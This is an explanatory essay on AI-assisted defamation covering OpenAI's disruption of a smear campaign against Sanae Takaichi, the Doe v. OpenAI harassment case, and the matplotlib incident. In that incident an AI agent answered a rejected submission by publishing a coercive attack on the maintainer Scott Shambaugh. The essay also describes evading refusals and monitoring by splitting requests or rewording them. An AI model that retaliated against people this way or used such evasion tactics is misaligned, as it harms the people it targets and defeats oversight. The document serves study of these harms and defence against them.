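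A published correction gives the system accurate text to find, but it can also repeat the false claim. After Germain's test, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that named herself the champion, and a chatbot still put Germain first. Germain suspects that the BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. Varnholt would face the same risk if she published a denial. Her safest wording would probably state the truth, that she resigned to take a better job, without using the word "fraud".

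## Refusing and banning the attacker: the planned smear of Japan's prime minister

A provider can try to stop an instructed attack when the attacker asks its model for help, before any false page exists. The model can refuse, and the company can monitor what the user does next and close the account. OpenAI did all three with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi shortly before she became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

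### A refused plan and a polished report

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the request. In mid-October, after Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, the user asked ChatGPT to help write a six-part plan. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about her. They would attack her stance on immigration, partly by sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention to American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

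ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. The user went quiet until the end of October, then asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out the one about Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

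OpenAI's investigators found this hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site popular with Japanese artists. One meme showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph of a representative of Issuikai, a nationalist group, with the claim that the two had met secretly. In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By November 28, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views. The posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. Those removals may explain the campaign's failure better than ChatGPT's refusal does.

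The Takaichi campaign was one of many that the user called "cyber special operations". According to the status reports, there were 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

Chinese dissidents may have suffered far more than Takaichi. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive, and false claims that tied three dissidents to a sex scandal. OpenAI found older posts online that closely matched both descriptions. The user also reported that some targets had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of this, and people who write status reports have reason to exaggerate.

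### What exposed the account

The refusal blocked one request, but the user's account still worked two weeks later. ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign but seems to have edited the status reports about it. This difference makes some sense, because editing an office report does little direct harm to Takaichi.

The user exposed the operation by treating ChatGPT like a diary, according to Lyngaas in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*. The entries contained rare hashtags and names of targets that investigators could search for. One entry described a website that published dissidents' personal information. Its unusual title matched that of a site OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in May 2024. Other operators had been just as careless. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025)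 describes Chinese propagandists who had ChatGPT write performance reviews of their covert work.

OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the account or when it issued the ban. The refusal may have triggered a review, or an investigator may have come across the hashtags first. Either way, the published evidence comes from many conversations. This fits OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which says the company looks at patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions".

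The ban came last and probably achieved the least. One user lost access to one tool, while hundreds of colleagues kept using others. The ban also cut off the status reports. A company that bans a user after the first refusal may never learn about the rest of an operation, but waiting puts the targets at risk. A short wait can be worthwhile with a state campaign, but it would make no sense with Ilse Varnholt's former business partner, whose entire operation is five fake reviews.

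### An attack in harmless pieces

The mid-October request was easy to refuse because the user put the target, the purpose and the fake accounts in one plan. The user could instead have asked, over several days, for a summary of Takaichi's statements on immigration, a Japanese translation of a complaint about beef prices, and a polite email from a foreign nurse in Osaka to her local politician. A student, translator or novelist might ask for any of these, so a model given only one of the requests would have no good reason to refuse it.

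Splitting the request into pieces hides its purpose from the model, but the pieces still come from the same account and concern the same person. A monitoring system can look for the combination of invented speakers, a real target, and many versions of one complaint.

A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that 2% of ordinary users' conversations, and 50% of an attacker's, include a text in which an invented person complains about a real one. One such conversation proves very little, but a monitor could examine ten conversations per account and flag the account if at least five contain such a text. If the conversations were independent, this rule would flag 62% of attackers and fewer than one ordinary user in a million.

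Real conversations are not independent, so a comedy writer who puts politicians into sketches could trigger the rule every week. A flag should therefore lead to a human review, not an automatic ban. An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts or companies, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did with several providers. Each company then sees only two or three requests that look innocent. A victim's complaint can help a company connect them, which is one of the issues in the lawsuit Doe v. OpenAI.

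Monitoring therefore suits large campaigns, which need a lot of text and leave a long record of activity. Varnholt's former partner needs only one conversation, so if the model doesn't refuse him then, there will be no pattern to find until the reviews are online.

### How often models refuse to defame

The partner's chances depend on which model he asks. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful requests, 13 of them about defamation, to 16 models, counting reasoning modes separately. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each answer delivered what the user had asked for. On a sample of 100 answers, its verdicts matched human ones 95% of the time.

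| Model | Open-weight | Defamation requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 | No | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 17% |

There were so few requests that the gap between 83% and 92% is about one answer. Chance is less likely to explain Gemini's low figure, but that figure leaves out requests that Google's service blocked before the model could reply. Across all types of harm, such blocks affected almost a tenth of the requests to Gemini and the same share of those to Grok. All of these companies have had time to change their models since.

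The two Llama results show that an open-weight model can refuse as often as a closed one, and that a larger model does not necessarily refuse more. OpenAI's older GPT-4o declined only 42% of the defamation requests, so the company's later models seem to have improved considerably.

The test is only a rough guide to attacks on real people, because a request can count as defamation without naming anyone. One example that Li and colleagues reproduce asks for a plan to ruin "someone's career" through libel or slander, and an early Claude model supplied it. The partner would ask for something more specific, and he could claim that Varnholt's employer dismissed her for fraud. A model usually can't check that claim, but it can recognize that he wants five reviews by colleagues who do not exist. This is reason enough to refuse, whether or not the claim is true.

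He might still get his reviews by rewording the request. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tested requests for misleading rhetoric, found that Claude and GPT tended to refuse the same prompts because of how the prompts framed the task, not because of the claims they contained. If that also holds for reviews, the models might refuse "write five fake reviews" but comply with "write five sample testimonials for a training exercise".

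### Rules and identity checks

Both leading American providers forbid what the partner wants. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit harassment, defamation and impersonation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and explicitly bans misleading information about a person, coordinated harassment and fake reviews. It also bans planting misleading pages for search engines and AI systems to find, and opening a new account to get around a ban.

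Until October 2022, OpenAI enforced its rules in advance by requiring developers to get approval for applications built on its models. In November 2022, it stopped requiring them to register their applications at all and relied on monitoring. Its latest rules, in force since November 20, 2026, require approval for law enforcement uses and for businesses that give others direct access to its models. A Chinese police unit would now have to apply, but one that impersonates American immigration officials is unlikely to do so honestly.

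Identity checks are harder to evade than a form, but the companies use them selectively. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business may have to provide registration records and describe its activities or intended use, and that OpenAI may then screen it for risk. A person may have to show a passport or similar document and take a selfie. A customer who fails the check still keeps any existing access. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company asks users for such documents "occasionally". Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", along with routine checks on the integrity of its platform.

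The partner's name and passport are real, and neither a passport check nor a business register would show that he hates Varnholt. The check could help later, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder to return after a ban. It would also put his name on record, so Varnholt's lawyer could ask a court to order its disclosure.

There is little published evidence that any of this deters attackers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed about 52,000 of those bans, and Anthropic reversed 1,700. Enforcement is large in scale, but a high number of bans could reflect good detection, widespread abuse, or the same people coming back. The figures also combine every kind of violation, so they don't separately measure attacks on named people.

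The refusal in October did not deter the Takaichi user from returning to ChatGPT, and the publicity in February did not stop others from trying. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* announced bans on two more clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. No published evidence connects them with the earlier user. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because a company never sees the people its rules discourage.

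### Does refusal only move the attack elsewhere?

The Takaichi case is good evidence for the objection that a refused attacker will use another model, though it doesn't establish which model this attacker used. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign probably ran on Chinese models on the operators' own computers. OpenAI's chapter on the case is more cautious. It says the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT and, separately, that teams in the user's province claimed to have experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. On one Pixiv account, four of the five anti-Takaichi cartoons were labeled as AI-made, but OpenAI does not believe its models made them.

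An attacker can find a willing model without much difficulty. Two of the four models in *DeflectBench* refused most requests for misleading rhetoric, while the other two almost never refused. In an example from *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), a user asked how to spread a rumor to discredit an election result. Claude Sonnet 4 declined, but Grok 3 called the idea unethical and then listed the steps. If an attacker is willing to try several chatbots, the strictest company's policy matters much less than the most permissive one's.

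Defenders of refusal reply that switching models takes time and money, but the amount is trivial for an organization with hundreds of operators. A Chinese model could presumably have corrected the operators' Japanese too, so their clumsy first hashtag is weak evidence that they missed ChatGPT's help. The partner has fewer resources, but he needs only five short reviews, which he could write by hand in an evening. A refusal might give him time to change his mind, which would help Varnholt, but the Takaichi case is no evidence that it would.

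Text is often the easiest part of an attack to produce. In another case from the February report, a user linked to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. When a social media company removes fake accounts, the attacker loses their audience, which is much harder to replace than the text.

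The claim that monitored models create evidence has better support. The Takaichi case supports it, and so does OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes an investigation that started with AI-written social media posts and uncovered a fake research institute whose website carried copied academic work. If the campaign had used an open-weight model on a private computer, the company would have had nothing to investigate.

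This argument supports monitoring more than refusal, though. The richest evidence against the Takaichi campaign came from requests that ChatGPT apparently carried out. If it had also refused to edit the status reports, the user might have left sooner, without revealing the hashtags. The advantage may also shrink over time, because anyone who reads OpenAI's reports can learn not to record their activities in ChatGPT.

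Refusing requests that openly include fake identities is still worthwhile, because honest users lose almost nothing. But a company that counts each refusal as an attack prevented will badly overestimate its protection. In this case, the campaign started within about two weeks of the refusal.

### Criticism, satire and reporting

Much of the six-part plan concerned immigration, prices, tariffs and Takaichi's political allies, and her opponents are entitled to attack her over these as harshly as they like. The invented foreign residents, the fake accounts and, later, the doctored photograph made the plan a smear. A model that refused anything hostile to a prime minister would refuse to help her legitimate critics, yet it would still write the polite email from an invented nurse.

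Older models made mistakes of this kind. In one example that Li and colleagues collected, a user crudely asked why the president is so stupid, and an early Claude model declined to make such claims about any individual. It could have explained what the president's critics object to. Llama 2 refused a request to draft a tweet in favor of legal abortion, even though the request attacked nobody.

Frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. On one set of prompts, the small open model Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless requests and Baichuan2-7B refused 6%, but they complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate (12% and 13%).

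Satire needs a different test from ordinary criticism because it makes false statements on purpose. Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts parody, satire and fiction that the author clearly discloses. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) shows why disclosure matters. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was the politician most often misrepresented in its entries, through AI-generated announcements of policies such as a tax on Christmas decorations and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. Either could work as satire, but these versions appeared to target people who already distrusted the government. They also followed a nearly identical template, which suggests an organized or copycat operation. The study could not assess whether they changed anyone's views.

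Even if a model's reply includes a request to label a joke, the label can be lost when somebody copies the text or crops the picture. The joke is safer if the words themselves are absurd.

In journalism, by contrast, a devastating accusation may be true. Suppose a reporter wants help with a draft and has bank records suggesting that a minister took bribes. The model cannot verify the records, but refusing would mainly protect the minister. It should help, tie each claim to a document, and point out any claim that has none. Likewise, if Varnholt's former partner has evidence of fraud, the model can offer to help him write one honest complaint in his own name. Such an offer would not be unusual, since 39% of refusals already came with some substantive alternative, according to Li and colleagues.

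OpenAI's rules are broader than this approach in one respect. They prohibit any use for political campaigning or lobbying. Read literally, that covers an honest candidate's speechwriter as well as a network of fake voters. This rule is easier to apply than one about deception, but it hurts a small opposition party more than a government that already employs many writers.

Bans can also be used to silence critics. The Takaichi user described a plan against the dissident Hui Bo on X, in which operators posted abusive replies to provoke him into arguing and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the cause. If AI companies banned users based on complaints alone, the same operators could get dissidents banned from chatbots too.

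## Monitoring a private harasser: Doe v. OpenAI

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi used hashtags, memes and fake accounts that investigators could find. A man who wants to ruin a former partner's reputation, however, may need only one chatbot account and his own email address, and she is probably little known outside her own circle.

In April 2026, a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe accused OpenAI of letting her former boyfriend do this with ChatGPT for months. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the allegations in their *Complaint* (2026). Doe did not have his chat logs when she sued and relied instead on documents he had sent her and emails to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

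### A score of 26%

Doe describes the man as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025, she urged him to see a mental health professional. He answered that ChatGPT now scored him "as a level 10 in sanity".

He also allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of psychological reports about her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another graded her on twelve dimensions, including "Truthfulness in Entry Contacts", and accused her of "covert psychological abuse". Several mentioned a nonexistent clinical citation style. Doe says he sent this material to her family, friends, managers and business associates, and to his own family.

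A manager might ignore an angry email from an employee's former boyfriend but hesitate to dismiss what looks like a clinical assessment of her, even though nobody has examined her.

If the allegations are true, this was an instructed attack, although the man may have believed all of it. Without the logs, it is harder to say how much the model added. Doe blames the design of GPT-4o, the model the man used. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", and retired the model in February 2026. Newer models might resist such a user better, but the case also concerns how OpenAI handled his account.

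### An alarm about the wrong danger

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told the man that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day after what it called a careful review. The next day, OpenAI restored his access and apologized, writing that it had closed the account incorrectly. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team decided to restore his access. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision in its email.

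Doe argues that the man's later arrest proves the original ban right. I think the weapons flag could still have been a false alarm. Days after the ban, he sent OpenAI a list of his ChatGPT-generated files, which dealt with suffocation, oxygen-starved fetuses and "Aerosol Mechanics". Such words might well trigger a chemical weapons detector. If so, the reviewer correctly judged whether he was building a weapon, but nobody checked whether he was harassing someone.

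It is unclear what the reviewer saw. Doe alleges that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but she knows these titles from a screenshot the man sent around September 25, four weeks after the review, so either conversation could be newer than the review. The second title may also be less sinister than it looks. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses.

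The twelve-part report on Doe is better evidence. By August 31, the man had sent OpenAI's safety team a link to it while demanding his paid subscription back. The report used her full name, and he called it "AI scientific research". The team told him to make sure he was logged into the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. Yet OpenAI's rules, as Doe's lawyers quote them, banned harassment, defamation and "social scoring" of individuals.

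Doe wrote to OpenAI on November 13. She named the man, gave his email address, and called him her stalker. She also described a report that scored her "31.2 out of 120" (again 26%) and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. A support employee replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she never heard from the company again.

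This failure is the hardest to excuse because Doe emailed OpenAI specifically about harassment and identified the account, whereas the earlier warnings had reached the company as a weapons alert and a subscription problem. The public record does not show whether anyone examined the account.

A ban in November would have helped less than the lawsuit suggests. Most of the later threats Doe lists were voicemails and a text message, which the user didn't need AI to send. The exception is from December 31, when he allegedly had ChatGPT convert a sentence hinting that she might be dead into Base64, a common way to encode data as plain characters, and sent it to her and her family to decode. A ban would mainly have stopped new reports, unless he had switched to another company's model. But he had told Doe he had put "thousands of hours" into ChatGPT, so he probably would have found it harder to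 replace than most attackers do.

### What OpenAI agreed to do

Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility, but it ordered his release on April 8 because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail. The charges were dismissed for the same reason, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

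Doe's lawyers then asked OpenAI to close his account permanently, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and any other targets, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" and to take steps against new ones. It did not commit to the other requests.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe, unless "the situation" meant the alleged stalker's release.

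On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. OpenAI had objected that cutting someone off from ChatGPT entirely would restrict free speech too broadly. Volokh also sees a serious constitutional problem, partly because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear him. A company can close an account voluntarily without raising this problem, so acting on an abuse report is simpler than waiting for a judge.

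Kahn's order is the latest ruling I know of in the case. It does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent or whether Doe's account of events is accurate.

### Signals that also fit the victim

A former boyfriend who harasses a woman by email is harder to detect than a political campaign, because he leaves no public hashtags to search for and a monitoring system has no reason to flag her name. Many people also write to chatbots about breakups, so ten conversations about one woman may only mean that the user misses her.

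Three signals could still reveal a campaign: a user names the same private person over weeks, asks for documents that accuse or grade that person, and then asks for help sending them to the person's relatives or employer. The last signal is the most telling, but it may never appear, because anyone can email a file without help. Doe does not say that the user in her case asked ChatGPT for help sending the reports.

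Unfortunately, the same signals would fit somebody in Doe's position, who might use a chatbot to write repeatedly about one man, draft a document that calls him a stalker, and send it to a company or the police. An employee preparing a grievance or a parent in a custody dispute would show similar signals.

A document's recipients help distinguish a victim from a harasser, since a victim usually writes to people who can intervene, not to everyone the other person knows. Its form also helps, because someone recording abuse needs dates and events but has little use for an integrity score.

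A request to score a named private person's character is therefore a fairly good signal, and the model could also refuse it. Doe wants a court to go further and stop ChatGPT from producing any clinical-style analysis of an identifiable person. Read broadly, such an order could also stop ChatGPT from answering a daughter who asks whether her father's forgetfulness might be dementia.

### Hundreds of false alarms for each harasser

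Even a good detector flags mostly innocent people when very few users are harassers. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 10,000 of them (1 in 50,000) use it in a given month to harass someone they know. A detector that catches 90% of the harassers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 harassers and about 5 million innocent users, or about 556 innocent users for each harasser.

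These figures are assumptions, and the share of harassers is the least certain. If it were ten times higher, there would be about 56 innocent users for each harasser found. A more precise detector has the same effect:

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number per month | Per harasser found | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 556 | 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 56 | 530 |
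| 0.01% | 50,000 | 5.6 | 61 |

The last column assumes that a reviewer works 160 hours a month and spends ten minutes on each review, which is a short time to decide whether somebody is a stalker or a victim.

The table also makes the more precise detectors look too good, because it assumes that they catch 90% of the harassers. A company would usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which means missing more harassers. If the detector in the last row caught only 40%, it would miss 6,000 of the 10,000 harassers and flag about 12 innocent users for each harasser it caught.

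An abuse report changes this calculation. Suppose that only one report in ten is true, and that the detector flags 20% of the wrongly accused, a much higher rate than before, because they too may have been writing about the person who reported them. Out of 1,000 reports, it would flag 90 of the 100 harassers and 180 of the 900 people wrongly accused. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, that is two innocent users for each harasser, and one reviewer could check all 270 accounts in a little over a week.

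So I would spend money on answering reports before building a better detector. But a victim must know which company to contact. Doe knew because the man had written to her about his use of ChatGPT, but Ilse Varnholt could not tell from five fake reviews which chatbot had written them, if any had.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

A company has to extract names from everybody's conversations and count them to notice that one name recurs. This would create a record of who writes about whom, including people's affairs, illnesses and abusive partners. Many of the people named in it would never have used the chatbot or agreed to any terms.

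Human review adds to the intrusion. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. With the least precise detector in the table, reviewers would read the conversations of 5 million innocent people every month.

Other people can also demand any records a company keeps. In a separate lawsuit involving news organizations, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to the National Law Review. An index of names would be useless with those details removed. Stanford CIS (2025), a center for internet law, asks whether OpenAI would challenge a government warrant for an account if the prompts concerned protest, abortion or immigration status. A record built to protect women from stalkers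 could also help the authorities find a woman who had asked a friend about an abortion and then discussed it with ChatGPT.

A company could avoid much of this by searching only after a complaint. Doe supplied her own name and the man's email address, so OpenAI could have searched one account for one name. A company could also keep automatic counts within a single account, delete them after a few weeks, and show nothing to a human reviewer until several signals appeared together. This would miss slow harassment campaigns, but it would not create a permanent list of names.

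### Should a company warn the target?

Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have warned her, because it alone knew what the man was writing about her. A warning can give a target time to change her routine or seek a protective order. California's highest court set a precedent in 1976, when it decided that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI has also accepted some responsibility for alerting the authorities. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its procedure for referring users to the police. Victims' families have since accused it of ignoring the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (Miller, 2026, *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*).

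In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no legal duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, but a chatbot company may have only a few paragraphs that could be fiction, venting or a real plan.

A company cannot justify sending automatic warnings when so many would be false alarms. With 556 innocent users flagged for each harasser, it would frighten hundreds of people for each one it helped. Each false warning that a former partner might be dangerous would itself be a damaging false statement about a named person. A warning could reach the wrong Ilse Varnholt, or provoke the man it named if he learned that she had received it. A stalker could also pose as a worried target to find out what a woman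 had told ChatGPT about him.

These objections are much weaker once the target has come forward and a reviewer has found a specific threat. I think the company should then alert the police and, after checking the target's identity, tell her that it has done so. For harassment without a threat, closing the account and telling her would usually be enough, and would not reveal the man's conversations. Doe had asked for the ban and offered to provide documents, so OpenAI would not have had to look for her.

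## An agent attacks a software maintainer: the matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Unlike Jane Doe, who knew who was harassing her and which company's chatbot he used, Shambaugh didn't know who was behind the agent or which company's model it used. The incident is the best-known real candidate for an instrumental attack because no evidence has emerged that a person asked for it, though the evidence that nobody did is incomplete.

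### A closed submission

Matplotlib's developers work on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes. They had listed a small speed improvement there as a task for beginners. Shambaugh, who had found the improvement, explains on The Shamblog that he spent more time describing it than programming it would have taken, because he wanted to teach a newcomer. The project also requires every new contribution to involve a person who understands the change.

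The agent submitted code for the task anyway. It measured a 36% reduction in the running time of one operation. Shambaugh recognized that the submitter was an AI agent and closed the submission, noting that the task was for human contributors.

According to the agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him. It used the comparison with its own submission to accuse him of hypocrisy. It published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website and linked to it in the discussion of the closed submission. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted that comment and posted a new one. By the log's account, two hours passed from the submission to the attack.

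The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity about being replaced. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the web and, according to The Shamblog, presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized in the discussion and in a separate post, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. They said that when the agent reported the negative reactions, they only told it to "act more professional". The agent ran for six days after the attack, and The Shamblog notes that the operator never explained why they left it running. The Decoder, a technology news site,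 reports that the operator apologized to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

### Readers who took the agent's side

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to the attack instead of to his account or the full discussion. His count is informal, but the pattern is plausible because the attack left out the reason for reserving the task. A reader who saw only the attack would see that the project had rejected one programmer's faster code and accepted another's slower code.

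The comparison was also misleading because the maintainers would not have accepted the same code from a person. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular computer to be worth adding.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had experimented with similar agents, so he did not mistake the author for an obsessive stranger who might hurt him. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers. He could also spend hours that day writing a reply, which news outlets picked up. If a sales agent publicly accused Ilse Varnholt of fraud, she might have none of these advantages. Publicity also hurt Shambaugh, because it led to the article in which Ars Technica attributed invented quotes to him.

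### Did somebody order the attack?

A hidden instruction from the operator, a combative personality file, or pressure to get the code accepted may have caused the attack. More than one of these could have contributed.

The main reason to suspect a hidden instruction is that outsiders can see the agent's activity on GitHub but not the operator's messages to it. The operator is anonymous and could have made up the personality file they released. One sentence of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the denials around it suggest a missing "not". A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. This could have given the operator a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably created it.

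Shambaugh has collected a good deal of evidence on the other side. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It researched and wrote faster than a person could. Its posts read like typical AI text, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling errors. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble.

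Most of this evidence shows only that software wrote and posted the text. An operator could send a one-line order at any point in a 59-hour stretch, and the GitHub activity would look the same. The agent did comment that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But the agent confused itself with its operator in the same comment, so Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

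Skeptics have focused on this gap. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a short blog entry on the case, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and noted that humans had produced much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The AI Incident Database, which republished a post from The Shamblog, put "allegedly" in the title of its entry. Willison (2026) was more easily persuaded and described the agent as autonomous enough to have responded to the closure with the post.

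Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These odds seem reasonable to me, though perhaps a little generous to the operator, since some of the evidence is the operator's own account. The skeptics are right that nobody has shown that the agent acted on its own. Settling the question would require the complete messages between the operator and the agent.

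### What the personality file explains

OpenClaw's default personality file tells an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. The version that the operator released went further, calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructing it to support free speech and not to let humans or AI bully it.

The operator may not have written the whole file. The misspelled lines look human, but others look like AI writing, and the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator claimed not to know when two of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh therefore splits his 75% between an operator who wrote a provocative file and an agent that gradually edited its own file, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook. I don't think this changes the operator's responsibility much, because the file takes about two minutes to read and includes an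 instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes.

The file does not resemble a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt for getting around a model's safeguards. It does not mention Shambaugh or contain an instruction to lie. Wilson and colleagues' test of a "Contrarian" file makes it plausible that the file set the tone. But it does not explain why the attack happened when it did, because the agent presumably loaded much the same text in many sessions in which it attacked nobody.

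The rejection explains the timing better. The agent's log lists the closed submission as an obstacle and the post as a "counterattack". *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The log supports this only partly. Its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down", possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and recording future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The first two could have helped get the code accepted, but the last looks more like a campaign. The agent also wrote the log after the attack, so the log may be another text in the style of an online feud rather than a record of what caused the attack.

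The operator's ordinary instructions may matter as much as the file or the rejection. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and document its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Writing a post about the rejection was therefore part of the agent's job, and the post could become an attack without anyone ordering one.

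Researchers could separate these causes by giving agents the same rejection with the default file or the combative one, and with or without the duty to blog, then counting the attacks. They would need to know which model to use, but the operator switched between several, and Shambaugh's account does not identify the one that wrote the post.

### The missing defenses

The operator reviewed nothing before publication. An approval step would have shown them the draft, but someone who tells an agent not to ask might have approved it without reading it.

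Providers' monitoring was also weak, because the operator switched between providers and no company saw everything the agent did. But the attack on Shambaugh took only two hours, and a single model may have written the whole post. If so, one provider had the full text, including his name and the speculation about his insecurity, and either did not detect the attack or did not act in time.

Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if somebody asked for it on their websites. That may be true, but if nobody ordered the attack, the model had no such request to refuse. It had a closed submission, a combative personality and instructions to blog, so it would have had to reject its own draft to prevent the harm.

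The file did contain one rule, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", which was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Everything else was "fair game". Applying that rule meant judging whether the target deserved the criticism, and the file also instructed the agent to stand firm whenever it was right. An instruction never to publish anything about a named person would have been much easier to follow, and software could have checked the draft for names.

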